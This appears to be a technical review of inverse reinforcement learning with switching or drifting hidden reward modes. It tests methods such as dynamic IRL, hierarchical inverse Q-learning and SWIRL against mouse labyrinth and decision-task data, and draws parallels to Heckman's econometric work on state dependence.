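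The evidence for modes is how quickly one person's choices stop agreeing as the time between them grows. An analyst can learn almost nothing about how long the walker keeps a goal from two turns made a year apart. An analyst looking for modes should therefore record people without long gaps, while one looking for types should observe them under varied conditions. Hu and Shum's theorem relies on another source of evidence, which is how the hidden state affects changes in the observed state.

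Chen and colleagues cite both theorems to justify identifying models with hidden types. But all the types in their model have the same transition probabilities, so only Kasahara and Shimotsu's result could apply.

Bunting replaces the untestable condition with assumptions about the payoffs. He assumes that the payoffs are weighted sums of observed circumstances, that enough of these circumstances vary continuously and affect the payoffs, that the shocks follow an extreme value distribution, and that the discount factor is known. Under these assumptions, he proves that types with different weights behave differently enough, and that the data determine the number of types if that number is finite. But his assumptions exclude hidden states that follow a Markov chain, so the result doesn't apply to modes.

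### From a policy to a reward

An analyst who has recovered a mode's policy faces the same ambiguity as in ordinary IRL, where Cao and colleagues count one free number per state. To see what these numbers do, choose any number Φ(s) for each state and change the reward to

r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Every action value in state s then falls by Φ(s). The differences between these values stay the same, and so does the policy. This change is called potential shaping. If Φ is the same in every state, the shaping adds a constant to every payoff.

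Suppose Φ is 10 at the park gates and zero everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. The reward for stepping up to the gates rises by 9, and the reward for any action taken there falls by 10, which discounts to 9 one step earlier. The two changes cancel, so the walker has no more reason to visit the gates than before. But an analyst who marks the inferred rewards on a map would see an extra reward of 9 for going to the gates and might conclude that the walker likes them.

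Watching her in another environment can distinguish the shaped reward from the original. If builders divert the path so that the same step leads back to the lane, the shaped reward still gives 9 for the step but no longer subtracts 10 afterwards. It now predicts that she will take the step more often, whereas the original reward doesn't.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study an experimenter who can choose the environments in which the demonstrator acts. The demonstrator always behaves optimally and has a reward that depends only on the state. They prove that adding a constant to this reward, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, so no experiment can distinguish rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 from rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. If the experimenter can set any transition probabilities,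 a small number of well-chosen environments removes all other ambiguity.

A reward of zero everywhere also fits any optimal behaviour, since it makes every policy equally good. A Boltzmann demonstrator avoids this problem, because with zero reward it would choose all actions equally often. If the demonstrator has modes, the experimenter also has to match them between environments and assume that moving a wall doesn't change any mode's reward.

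Econometricians usually settle the ambiguity by assumption. Hu and Shum follow Magnac and Thesmar (2002) in assuming that one action, such as doing nothing, has a payoff of zero in every observed and hidden state. The choice probabilities give the difference in value between each other action and this reference action. Since the reference action has no immediate payoff, its value comes entirely from the future, and the analyst can calculate it by repeated substitution and then work out the other payoffs. The analyst also has to supply the discount factor and the distribution of the random shocks.

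These assumptions affect the conclusions. Bunting cites Norets and Tang (2014), who show that the payoff assigned to the reference action can change predictions about behaviour in new circumstances. A further problem with several modes is that doing nothing may be more pleasant in some than in others. A mouse probably minds sitting still more when it is thirsty than when it has just drunk.

### Comparing rewards between modes

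A naive demonstrator plans for each mode separately, so the analyst can choose a different Φ for each one. Adding 100 to every payoff in park mode doesn't change what a naive walker does in either mode. So even if the inferred reward is 5 for the shop in one mode and 3 for the park in the other, she may not get more out of going to the shop.

Comparing the strength of preferences between modes also requires choices to be equally noisy in both, as with the chatbot raters. If the walker's noise scale in park mode is 2 instead of 1, her preference for the correct turn there has a strength of 4.4 instead of 2.2. If an AI assistant added up a naive user's inferred rewards across modes, the total would therefore depend partly on the analyst's conventions.

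Foresight can help, but only if the analyst also restricts the rewards. If the reward has a separate entry for every action, place and mode, there is still one free number for each combination of place and mode. Suppose instead that the two feeders are equally good in themselves for the hungry mouse that will soon be thirsty. Its preference for the feeder near the water then measures the value of water relative to the noise in its hungry choices. If the same drink seems worth only half as much relative to the noise in its thirsty choices, the mouse's choices are twice as noisy when it is thirsty.

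It is harder to infer how much better it is to be in one mode than another. If the modes change regardless of what the demonstrator does, adding a constant to one mode's rewards changes the value of every action by the same amount, so the constant doesn't affect the choices of even a demonstrator that anticipates mode changes. The constant can be recovered only if the demonstrator's actions affect which mode comes next.

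Suppose a foreseeing mouse gets a single offer of water. The drink is worth 1 in itself and makes the mouse sated for a while. Each sated step is worth 1 more than a thirsty one, whatever the mouse does. With γ = 0.9, a drink that keeps the mouse sated for one step is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so the mouse accepts 87 percent of such offers. If a change of diet makes it stay sated for three steps after a drink, the drink is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 = 3.44, and the mouse accepts 97 percent.

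An analyst who sees only one of these acceptance rates can't tell how much of the value comes from drinking and how much from being sated. Together, the two rates give two equations in two unknowns, as long as the diet doesn't change how much the mouse enjoys the drink itself. A naive mouse would accept 73 percent of offers in both cases, because it doesn't expect the drink to change its mode.

### Rare modes and wrong policies

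The theorems assume that the analyst knows the distribution of the data exactly. Real records are only samples, and they contain especially little data on rare modes. Suppose the walker also visits the library, but is heading there at 1 percent of junctions, for five junctions at a time on average. A record of 1,000 junctions contains about two such trips. Even an analyst who knew which ten junctions belonged to them would estimate her probability of leaving library mode, which is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.13. Two trips are also too few to show whether she usually goes there from the shop or the park.

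The inferred reward can also be wrong when the modes are right, if the demonstrator doesn't follow a Boltzmann policy. Suppose the walker follows such a policy at nine junctions out of ten and turns at random at the tenth because she is looking at her phone. At a junction where turning left is worth 6.9 more than turning right, a Boltzmann policy would make her turn left 99.9 percent of the time. With the lapses, she turns left only 95 percent of the time, and the analyst infers a difference of 2.9. If turning left were worth twice as much, the analyst would still infer 2.9. A longer record would make this estimate more precise but wouldn't correct the error.

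## Sudden switches or gradual drift in animal behaviour

A model with modes assumes that the reward changes all at once. But thirst fades and fatigue builds up over time, so an animal's rewards may change gradually. The model would then represent that gradual change as a series of sudden switches. Researchers have fitted both switching models and gradual-change models to the same recordings of mice in a labyrinth.

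### The labyrinth

The recordings come from *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues, 2021). The labyrinth is a binary tree in which the path from the entrance splits in two six times, giving 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, or 127 locations. At a junction, a mouse can stay, turn left, turn right or go back. Ten mice were short of water and could drink from a port at one dead end. Ten others were not short of water and had no port. Each mouse moved freely between its home cage and the dark labyrinth for seven hours.

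A mouse made about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour. After ten drinks, it could make correct choices worth ten bits, equivalent to picking one option out of 1,024. Many mice improved abruptly from one minute to the next, and Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that they had a sudden insight into the layout. An abrupt change in a mouse's route may therefore reflect learning rather than a new goal. For this reason, the analyses of goals described below mostly leave out the early part of the recordings.

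### Goal maps with drifting weights

Dynamic IRL, the method of Ashwood and colleagues, gives the reward at location s and time t as

r_t(s) = Σ w_k(t) u_k(s)

where u_k is a goal map, w_k(t) is its weight at time t, and the sum runs over the maps. For a trajectory of 20 seconds, a separate reward for every location at every second would need 127 × 20 = 2,540 numbers. Two maps with their weights need (127 + 20) × 2 = 294.

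Each weight follows a random walk, so it equals its value one second earlier plus a normally distributed change with standard deviation d. This prior penalises a change of size x by x²/(2d²). A jump of 1 within one second therefore receives ten times the penalty of the same change spread evenly over ten seconds. The method can still infer a jump if the recorded choices provide strong enough evidence for it.

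The fit starts from random maps and weights. The algorithm first holds the weights fixed and adjusts the maps by gradient ascent, with a penalty on large values. It then holds the maps fixed and adjusts the weights. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle. Ashwood and colleagues choose the number of maps and the strength of both penalties by the score on held-out trajectories.

For the thirsty mice, this score levelled off at two maps. One map has a large reward at the water port and the other has a large reward at home. A third map only duplicated the water map. When a mouse entered the labyrinth, the weight on the water map was high. That weight then fell while the weight on the home map rose, and after about six seconds home was more rewarding than the water port.

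Ashwood and colleagues attribute the change at six seconds to satiation and fatigue, but that is a short time for a mouse to tire. The port lies behind six junctions, so a mouse that moved one location per second would reach it after about six seconds. The change may simply mark when most of the mice had drunk.

For the other cohort, a model with two reward maps again scored best. One map has a high reward at home. The other, which Ashwood and colleagues call the "explore" map, has rewards in many places, with a very low value at home and a very high one at a location near home. The dead end where the thirsty mice found water had almost exactly the average reward, so the method did not infer a water goal for mice that had no water to find. This comparison can't separate the effect of thirst from that of the water port, because the cohorts differed in both.

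### One timetable for every trajectory

The weights depend on the time since the start of a trajectory, and all trajectories share them. Suppose one mouse goes straight to the water and another wanders first. At the twentieth second, the first mouse is on its way home and the second is still thirsty, but the model has to use the same reward weights for both.

Ashwood and colleagues therefore selected trajectories that followed a similar course. They measured the difference between two trajectories by the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one into the other, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar ones. This left 200 trajectories for the thirsty mice and 207 for the others. The selection also removed about the first 25 trajectories of each animal, when the mice were still learning.

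Selecting trajectories makes the model more plausible but the data less representative. Ashwood and colleagues fitted the model to about 4,000 decisions, whereas the recordings of the ten thirsty mice contain about 150,000 when sampled once a second after the first 20 minutes. The selected trajectories are also the most likely to fit a shared timetable.

Using the same weights for every animal can make abrupt changes look gradual. Suppose five mice switch from water to home in a single step, after four, five, six, seven and eight seconds. The proportion still looking for water falls from 100 percent to 80, 60, 40, 20 and then zero. A model with one timetable for all the mice would probably describe this as a steady decline, although no mouse had an intermediate reward. The grid simulations by Ashwood and colleagues do not test for this error, because every run followed the same weights.

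An observer can also mistake gradual drift for a sudden switch, because under a Boltzmann policy a gradual change in reward can produce a sudden change in choices. Suppose the value of heading for water, compared with heading home, falls steadily from 20 to −20 over 12 seconds. The probability of heading for water drops from 0.95 to 0.05 in less than two seconds, as the difference in value passes from 2.9 to −2.9. The observer would see an abrupt change of goal, and a model with two modes would fit the choices well.

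### Discrete strategies in perceptual decisions

Some evidence for abrupt changes comes from simpler tasks, in which a mouse reports what it has seen or heard by choosing left or right. Researchers usually start by modelling these choices with a regression whose weights are fixed. In *Standardized and reproducible measurement of decision-making in mice*, for example, the probability of choosing right depends on a weighted sum of the stimulus contrast, the outcome of the previous trial and a constant bias.

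A hidden Markov version gives each hidden state its own weights. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* describes these states as distinct decision rules. A separate study by Zoe Ashwood and colleagues in *Nature Neuroscience* (2022) concluded that mice alternate between discrete strategies in perceptual decisions.

Suppose a mouse guesses on 30 percent of trials and attends to the stimulus on the rest. If it is right 50 percent of the time when it guesses and 95 percent of the time when it attends, it makes errors on 18.5 percent of all trials. With fixed weights and equally difficult stimuli, the chance of an error right after another error would also be 18.5 percent. If the mouse instead attends or guesses for many trials at a time, that chance is about 41 percent.

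Such clusters of errors are strong evidence against a fixed strategy but weaker evidence for sudden switches, because a mouse whose attention faded slowly would also make its errors in clusters. That mouse would have long stretches with error rates of 10, 20 or 30 percent, whereas a mouse that switched suddenly would always have an error rate of 5 or 50 percent. The same regression could represent slow fading if its weights followed a random walk, so an analyst can compare that version with the switching model on held-out trials.

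The hidden Markov version can also pick out periods of good performance. *Striatal pathways oppositely shift cortical activity along the decision axis* applies it to mice judging whether more cues appeared on the left or the right. The model has weights for the difference in cues, the previous choice and its reward, a bias, and whether a laser was inhibiting a brain pathway. The paper chooses the number of states by setting aside about a fifth of the sessions at a time and scoring the fitted models on them.

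These states describe how a mouse chooses, not what it finds rewarding, and it may want the water equally whether it is attending or guessing. Its attention could easily lapse in an instant while its thirst fades over ten minutes, so discrete strategies need not contradict the continuously changing rewards of dynamic IRL, although Zhu and colleagues argue that they do.

### Abrupt modes in the same labyrinth

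Zhu and colleagues tested directly for abrupt changes in reward by fitting hierarchical inverse Q-learning with one to four modes to the selected labyrinth trajectories. They held out a fifth of the trajectories. For the thirsty mice, adding modes raised the held-out score much more than adding maps did in dynamic IRL.

They also compared the models by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises each additional parameter. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning did better on this measure whenever it had more than one mode, and its own best score came with two. The policy leads along the shortest path to the port in the mode they label "thirsty", and back to the entrance in the "tired" mode. Mice were more likely to switch from thirsty to tired than the other way round.

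For the other cohort, the modes are "exploring" and "tired". A mouse in the exploring mode was more likely to leave it at the next step than to stay, so the mode lasted less than two steps on average. That is very short for a goal, and the mode may describe how mice move just after entering the labyrinth.

For this cohort, Ashwood and colleagues reported that dynamic IRL scored best with two maps. Zhu and colleagues used that team's published code and settings but found no benefit from adding maps. The disagreement matters because the explore map was the original analysis's most novel result.

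### Why the switching model predicted better

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a step function describes changes in animals' intentions better than a smooth function does, but their comparison varies several things at once.

| Part of the model | Dynamic IRL | Hierarchical inverse Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | One entry per location | One entry per location and action |
| Method of finding it | Gradient ascent | Linear equations |
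| Change over time | Gradual | Abrupt |
| Timing of the change | The same in every trajectory | Inferred for each trajectory |

The single-reward fits in the simulated grid showed that the reward and the solver make a difference even without switching. In the labyrinth, two modes have up to 1,016 reward entries, compared with 254 for two goal maps.

Timing may matter even more, because dynamic IRL must give all mice at the same place and second the same probabilities for their next move. If half are heading for water and half for home, it blurs the two goals, as a single reward does for the villager. A model that uses a mouse's earlier moves to infer where it is heading predicts the next move better. A drifting model with separate weights for each trajectory could gain much of this advantage without any sudden switches.

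This may also explain why Zhu and colleagues saw little difference in the grid when they let the weights of dynamic IRL drift faster. Faster drift allows a sharp change, but only at the same moment in every run, and the simulated demonstrator switched at different times in different runs.

A fair test would vary only whether the reward changes gradually or abruptly, using the same form of reward and the same solver throughout and inferring the timing separately for each trajectory. Zhu and colleagues did not run this comparison. They also picked the best start by its test score, as they did in the grid, which is riskier here because each cohort has only about 40 test trajectories. Their results therefore show that hierarchical inverse Q-learning predicts these mice better, but they do not show that the mice's rewards change in steps.

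### Three modes at two spouts

Zhu and colleagues also applied the method to a task with two water spouts, only one of which gives a reward at a time. Once a mouse has been in a block for at least 20 trials and has chosen correctly on 75 percent of the last 15, the other spout starts giving rewards instead. Nine mice completed 64 sessions of about 87 trials each. The state consists of the choices and outcomes of the last three trials, which allows 64 combinations. Longer histories made the predictions worse.

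Models with several modes predicted held-out sessions much better than a single-reward model. The information criterion supported either two or three modes, and Zhu and colleagues chose three because three modes were easier to interpret biologically.

| Mode | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | Stays after a reward and changes spout after an error |
| Disengaged | Stays after a reward and chooses at random after an error |
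| Exploration | Changes spout whatever happened |

The exploration mode appeared mainly at the start of a block and lasted only a few trials. It was more likely to appear then if the mouse had been in the exploitation mode just before the spouts changed. Zhu and colleagues infer that engaged mice explore deliberately, while disengaged mice explore only because they choose at random after errors.

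The mice chose correctly on 86 percent of trials in the exploitation mode, compared with 64 and 56 percent in the other two. This comparison is partly circular, because the model infers the modes from the same choices. A mouse that stays at a spout after an error is usually wrong again, and staying also counts in the model as evidence against the exploitation mode.

These modes are more like the strategies in perceptual tasks than like thirst or fatigue. A reward for changing spouts reproduces the behaviour, but the mouse presumably wants water in all three modes. The experiment also does not compare sudden switches with gradual drift, because Zhu and colleagues did not fit a model with gradually changing rewards to the data.

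### One mouse at a time

Two members of the group behind dynamic IRL later also used models that switch abruptly between modes. Jha, Geadah and Pillow wrote in *Modeling Complex Animal Behavior with Latent State Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the rewards in the earlier analysis had shown discrete switches, even though the model treated them as continuous. The 2022 dynamic IRL paper had described the same weights as tailing off while satiation and fatigue set in. Both are interpretations of a fitted curve, and neither paper tests one against the other.

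Jha and colleagues' new method is a hidden Markov reward model with one reward map per mode, fitted by expectation-maximisation. One prior favours staying in the same mode, and another favours similar rewards at neighbouring locations. The timing of reward changes no longer has to match across trajectories, so they could fit each of the ten thirsty mice separately. They used between 6,600 and 19,000 one-second steps per animal and left out the first 20 minutes.

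The score on held-out data typically stopped improving after three modes. Every mouse had a water-seeking mode, which took up 30 to 40 percent of its time. The other two modes rewarded different parts of the labyrinth. Five mice used all three modes about equally, while the other five mainly used the water-seeking mode and one exploring mode. In one animal, the probability of staying in a mode from one second to the next was between 0.93 and 0.95, so the modes lasted about 14 to 20 seconds on average.

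Jha and colleagues do not describe a home mode, although both analyses of the selected trajectories found one. The selection probably explains the difference, because it favours similar excursions that start and end at home, while the full recordings include a lot of wandering. This is a reason not to treat "thirsty" and "tired" as the two basic states of a mouse.

Fitting each mouse separately also removes the smoothing that a common timetable produces. But Jha and colleagues compared only models with different numbers of modes, and a model in which each mouse's weights drift at their own pace might predict the same steps equally well.

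### Mixtures of movements

Wang, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling*, argue against giving each moment a single label. A mouse can sniff while it walks, and grooming its back uses some of the same forelimb movements as grooming its side. They write each action value as a sum of "motifs":

Q(s, a) = Σ φ_i(s, a) u_i(t)

Each motif φ_i assigns a number to every state and action, and its weight u_i can change over time. Unlike goal maps, the motifs come from how states follow one another, before the analyst infers any goal. Several motifs can be active at once.

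Wang and colleagues tested this on mice moving freely in a cage, using the positions of eight body parts sampled 30 times a second. They used 64 motifs whose weights follow a random walk. The weights predicted human labels of the behaviour better than Keypoint-MoSeq, a hidden Markov method that assigns each moment to one discrete "syllable". They were also better at distinguishing real movements from mismatched pairs of positions and movements.

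The comparison gives the richer description an advantage, because Wang and colleagues estimate the weights for each new recording from that recording itself, and 64 weights per moment can hold far more detail than one label. The result also concerns movements within a second or so, which can change smoothly even when the animal's goal changes abruptly. A mouse that suddenly decides to go home still has to slow down and turn.

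Wang and colleagues do not test continuous change in the labyrinth. They first use the switching model of Ke and colleagues to divide the trajectories into water seeking, home seeking and exploration, and then fit one set of motif weights to each. Most motifs served mainly one of the three. Wang and colleagues attribute this to competition between the mouse's motivations.

A reward can also vary randomly without drifting or switching. Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat the reward for an action as a random draw, partly because dopamine signals vary a lot from trial to trial. A spout that always gives one drop and a spout that gives ten drops one time in ten have the same average, but a cautious animal would prefer the steady one. This randomness may explain some erratic choices, but it can't explain why thirsty mice head for water early in an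 excursion and for home later, because the distribution of rewards stays the same throughout.

### Thirst, arousal and the brain

A measurement taken from something other than the choices themselves would be better evidence for a mode, but the labyrinth analyses don't include one. The labels "thirsty" and "tired" are names for policies, not physiological measurements. Ashwood and colleagues and Jha and colleagues both propose comparing inferred rewards or modes with neural activity in future work.

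The evidence is better for the strategies in perceptual tasks. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* reports an experiment in which mice classified sounds as high or low, or moving gratings as closer to vertical or horizontal. The mice stood on a running wheel, and pauses of about five seconds between trials let their arousal fall, so they ranged from drowsy to highly aroused. They switched between several performance states, and their arousal and spontaneous movements predicted these dynamics.

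There is also neural evidence for distinct behavioural states. *Identifying the factors governing internal state switches during nonstationary sensory decision-making* reports that earlier work with hidden Markov models showed that mice rely on different neural circuits in different states. *Implications of hierarchical Markov models of behavior* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) describes a study by Weinreb and colleagues of mice in an open field. The five hidden states in that study's model, which include grooming, local investigation and social engagement, have correlates in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex.

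This makes it less likely that hidden states are just a convenient summary of choices, but it doesn't show that their causes change in steps. Arousal varies continuously, and a mouse might change strategy when its arousal crosses a threshold. Neural activity could also differ between the two ends of a gradual change, so the useful evidence would be the activity in between. None of these findings shows that an inferred reward for water follows an animal's thirst.

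### A choice that separates steps from drift

An experimenter could offer mice a compromise. Suppose a junction has three arms, one leading to water, one to a nest, and one to a box with some of both. Water is worth 5 to a very thirsty mouse and the nest is worth nothing to it. Once it has drunk enough, these values are reversed. The mixed box always provides 0.7 of each benefit. If the mouse chooses by a Boltzmann policy, it takes the arms with these probabilities:

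| Reward | Water arm | Mixed arm | Nest arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water only | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Halfway through a gradual change | 21% | 58% | 21% |
| Nest only | 1% | 18% | 81% |

If the reward drifts from water to nest, the mouse comes to favour the mixed arm midway through the change, taking it 58 percent of the time. If the reward switches in one step, the mouse takes the mixed arm 18 percent of the time both before and after the switch. That rate is the same whenever the switch happens, so the analyst can pool mice that switch at different times without making steps look like drift. With 50 choices from the middle of the change, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, far smaller than the gap between 18 and 58 percent.

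A third mode that values water and the nest equally would also make the mixed box popular. Several mixed boxes with different proportions would help to rule this out, because a drifting mouse's favourite should move through them in order. A thirsty mouse might also choose a mixed box because it expects to want the nest later. The experimenter would have to prevent this, and opening the boxes only briefly would remove most of the advantage of planning ahead.

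Varying the size of the drinks provides another test. If thirst changes the reward gradually, a series of small drinks should make the mixed arm more popular little by little. If each drink only raises the chance of a switch, the mixed arm should stay at 18 percent however small the drinks are.

Such an experiment looks feasible in a labyrinth that the experimenter can rearrange. Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus*, built a three-dimensional one and found that mice new to it learned a complex route after a few rewards and generalised to similar problems within a few hours. An experimenter could therefore teach mice which arm holds water and which holds the nest, swap the two, and check whether the mice follow the contents or turn the same way out of habit.

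## Telling a switching reward from missing state and memory

All the models fitted to these mice attribute changes in behaviour to sudden or gradual changes in reward. But a mouse may also act differently in the same place because of something the recording leaves out, such as whether the port is about to give water. Once the missing fact is added to the state, a fixed reward can be enough to explain the behaviour, as it was for the villager when the state included whether the bucket was full or empty.

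### One fixed reward on a larger state

The same step works for every foreseeing demonstrator. Define a larger state that consists of the place s and the mode m together. Its reward is R((s, m), a) = r(s, m, a), and its transition probabilities are

P((s′, m′) | (s, m), a) = P(s′ | s, a) τ(m′ | m)

Substituting these into the ordinary action-value equation gives exactly the equation for a demonstrator who foresees switches. Such a demonstrator with K switching rewards can therefore also be described as having one fixed reward and K times as many states. A different fixed reward on the larger state reproduces a naive demonstrator's policy. So whether a reward "switches" depends on what the analyst counts as part of the state.

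A reward machine makes the larger state explicit. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) defines a reward machine as a finite set of nodes, a labelling that assigns an event to each state, a rule that gives the next node from the current node and event, and a reward that depends on that same node and event. The villager's machine has two nodes, "empty" and "full". Reaching the well moves her from "empty" to "full", and reaching home with a full bucket gives a reward of 1 and moves her back to "empty". This is a switching model in which the node is the mode and every switching probability is 0 or 1 once the event is known.

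An analyst can investigate whether the recorded history determines the mode. The villager's history does, because her past positions show whether she has been to the well since she was last at home. But for the walker who changes her mind by chance, the predicted probability of a left turn stays between 0.27 and 0.73, however many of her past turns the analyst uses.

Even then, the record doesn't prove that she has goals. A second walker could have no goals, only a complicated habit. She first turns left with probability 0.5. After one left turn she turns left with probability 0.69, after two with probability 0.72, and after a right turn followed by a left with probability 0.62. An analyst would predict the same probabilities for the first walker after the same turns. If the second walker's habit keeps matching those predictions, every sequence of turns has the same probability for both women,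 because the probability of a sequence is the product of the predicted probabilities of its turns. The theorems on recovering modes don't help here, since they assume that each choice depends only on a hidden mode.

The analyst can rule out simpler habits. For example, a walker who remembered only her last turn would turn left with probability 0.69 after any left turn, whatever came before it. The habit that perfectly mimics hidden goals requires her to keep a running summary of all her turns. This is a good reason to doubt that she has it, but the data can't rule it out.

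### A port that runs dry

In the labyrinth, the port gave a thirsty mouse water at most once every 90 seconds. A mouse that drinks and leaves may have lost interest in water. Or it may want water as much as before but know that the port is dry for now. If it slightly prefers looking around to standing at a dry port, a fixed reward for drinking predicts that it will leave, wander and come back.

The second explanation needs one more variable, the time since the last drink. Counting this time in whole seconds from 0 to 90 turns 127 locations into 127 × 91 = 11,557 states. An analyst who leaves the variable out sees only that the mouse sometimes stays at the port and sometimes leaves, and a switching model will represent the difference as a change in the mouse's goals.

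Some of the apparent modes could come from this rule alone. In the selected trajectories, Zhu and colleagues' "thirsty" mode is followed by a "tired" mode in which the mouse heads for the entrance. A mouse waiting for the port to refill could produce the same sequence. The rule can't explain all the modes, though, because their analysis also needed more than one mode for the mice without a port.

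### Heckman's urns

Economists met the same problem when studying unemployment. People who have been out of work are more likely to be out of work again, and Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, separates two reasons. Unemployment may change a person's preferences, prices or constraints, for example because she misses out on experience that employers value. Heckman calls this true state dependence. Alternatively, people may differ in some lasting, unmeasured way that made some of them more likely to be unemployed all along, in which case he calls the link between past and future unemployment spurious.

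He illustrates this with people who repeatedly draw a ball from their own urn and experience the event if the ball is red.

| Urns at the start | After each draw | Counterpart in IRL |
|---|---|---|
| All alike | Nothing changes | One fixed reward |
| Different for each person | Nothing changes | Types |
| All alike | A red ball adds more red balls | Memory, or a reward machine |
| All alike | Random balls are replaced, whatever the draw | Modes that change by chance |

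In every row except the first, past draws help to predict the next one. Only in the third do they cause it.

The port's delay and the mouse's thirst both belong in the third row, though drinking changes a constraint in the first case and a preference in the second. Thirst also partly fits the fourth row, because it returns over time whatever the mouse does. Heckman's distinction therefore concerns whether the demonstrator's own past caused the change, not whether the reward or the situation changed. Knowing the cause is more useful to anyone who wants to influence the behaviour. For example, a temporary job programme has lasting benefits if unemployment itself does lasting damage, but its benefits end with the programme if unemployment only reveals who was already at risk.

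Heckman applied his model to the employment of married women. Among those past their childbearing years, earlier work made later work more likely, even after he allowed flexibly for unmeasured differences between the women. For younger women, the effect was weak. A Markov process described the unmeasured influences better than a permanent trait did, since their correlation faded as the time between choices grew. Methods that handled these influences badly greatly overstated the effect of past work. He also shows that ignoring them can distort the estimated effect of an observed variable, for example by making children seem to discourage work less than they do. Similarly, an IRL method that ignores a hidden mode can infer the wrong reward for a visible place.

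Later work on the same question repeatedly had to address what form the unobserved influences take. *Classification error in dynamic discrete choice models* reports, in its summary of earlier research, that Hyslop (1999) found a much smaller role for lasting differences between women once he let the unobserved influences persist and fade. Torgovitsky (2019) still calls separating state dependence from persistent heterogeneity a difficult identification problem, and develops a method that avoids assuming a particular functional form.

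### Rewards that depend on recent places

SWIRL, the method of Ke and colleagues, adds some memory to a switching model. The probability of switching modes depends on the animal's current place, and the reward in each mode depends on the last L places it occupied. They use the water port to explain why switching depends on place. A mouse that has just drunk is still near the port and will probably look for something else to do, while one far from it may have become thirsty again, so place stands in for the time since the last drink.

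They compare four versions, with and without place-dependent switching, and with L = 1 or L = 2. When L = 1, the version without place-dependent switching corresponds to the model of Zhu and colleagues, and the version with it corresponds to that of Nguyen and colleagues.

On a simulated five-by-five grid, only the version with both features recovered the rewards accurately from 160 runs of 500 steps, though place-dependent switching was enough to find the segments reliably. This result is a check that the algorithm works, because the simulation contained both features and the other versions could not represent both. The full version still gave reasonable results after Ke and colleagues shuffled up to 30 percent of the states and actions in the training data.

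For the labyrinth, they cut the full recordings of the ten thirsty mice into 238 trajectories of 500 steps, instead of selecting short, similar excursions. With three modes, which they named water, home and explore, both features improved the held-out score. A fourth mode mainly split "explore" into two similar halves.

In the full version, water segments consistently ended near a visit to the port, and home segments typically ended at the entrance. The other versions produced many rapid switches, and water segments with no visit to the port. The full version's result is a good sign because the algorithm had no information about where the port was. But once switching can depend on place, the model can easily represent a mode that ends on arrival at the port, and a reward machine with the event "reached the port" would behave the same way. If the fitted switching probabilities are close to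 1 at the port and the entrance, and close to 0 elsewhere, the hidden mode adds little to a record of which of the two places the mouse visited last.

The explore mode's reward partly reflects the port's delay. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.7 for arriving at the port from elsewhere, 0.4 for staying there and 1.0 for leaving. Ke and colleagues attribute this pattern to the 90-second rule. But these mice made roughly 2,000 decisions an hour, so 90 seconds is about 50 decisions. A reward that depends only on two places can encourage the mouse to leave after arriving, but it can't represent whether the water is back.

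Although the segments hardly changed, the held-out score rose as the memory length L increased from 2 to 3 to 4, the longest they tried. They suggest that a mouse which doesn't know the whole labyrinth relies on a longer history. The score may also have risen because four places reveal the direction and style of a mouse's movement better than two do, whatever the mouse wants.

This approach is practical only for short histories, because the number of states grows quickly with the number of places remembered, L. A mouse in a labyrinth can only stay or move to a neighbouring location, so there are 379 possible histories of two places and 4,249 of four. Sheng and colleagues overstate the problem when they object that the number of states grows as the number of places to the power L, which gives 127² = 16,129 states for L = 2 and 260 million for L = 4. Ke and colleagues fitted L = 4 in two to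 three hours. However, the number of possible histories more than triples with each extra step, so a history of 50 places is infeasible. A clock that records the time since the last drink covers the same period with 91 values.

### Memory that made predictions worse

The second dataset of Ke and colleagues comes from mice wandering in an empty arena. Software had already divided their behaviour into short movements such as grooming, sniffing and running. The researchers kept the nine most common and merged repeats, which left 159 trajectories of 300 movements. The state is the current movement and the action is the next one. Here L = 2 predicted held-out data worse than L = 1. Letting switching depend on the current movement, rather than on place as before, still helped.

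The paper gives two explanations that don't fit together well. One is that merging repeats and dropping rare movements made the time between steps irregular, which hides any effect of history. The other is that the behaviour has no long memory. If the first is right, the data can't support the second.

Beating the single-reward baseline is also no evidence for several modes, because that baseline must have been restricted or poorly fitted. It scored −2.206, presumably per step, while guessing uniformly among nine movements scores −2.197. Ruling out an immediate repeat, which never occurs in this data, improves the guess to −2.08. By the theorem of Cao and colleagues, a single reward that can differ for every pair of movements could match all the observed frequencies, so it should beat both guesses.

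SWIRL also did better than a hidden Markov model that estimates each mode's next movement directly, without a reward. Ke and colleagues conclude that learning rewards helps. But because SWIRL's reward is so unconstrained, both models can represent the same policies, and the advantage more likely comes from how the algorithms search or how they smooth their estimates.

The experiment also recorded dopamine in a part of the striatum, the only measurement that did not come from the choices themselves. The five inferred reward maps correlated with the average dopamine level at 0.40, 0.04, 0.18, 0.48 and 0.27. Two moderate correlations out of five are encouraging but not decisive. Three active modes were common early in a recording, and two that favour pausing took over later. Time since the start is therefore an obvious candidate for missing state, and an analyst could easily include it.

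### A network that carries the history

PRISM, the method of Sheng and colleagues, leaves the choice of memory to a recurrent neural network, which updates an internal summary at each step. A softmax turns the summary into a weight for each mode. If f(t, m) is the weight for mode m at step t, the responsibility is

g(t, m) = f(t, m) π(a_t | s_t, m) / Σ f(t, k) π(a_t | s_t, k)

where the sum runs over all modes k. The rewards then come from inverse action-value iteration, as in hierarchical inverse Q-learning.

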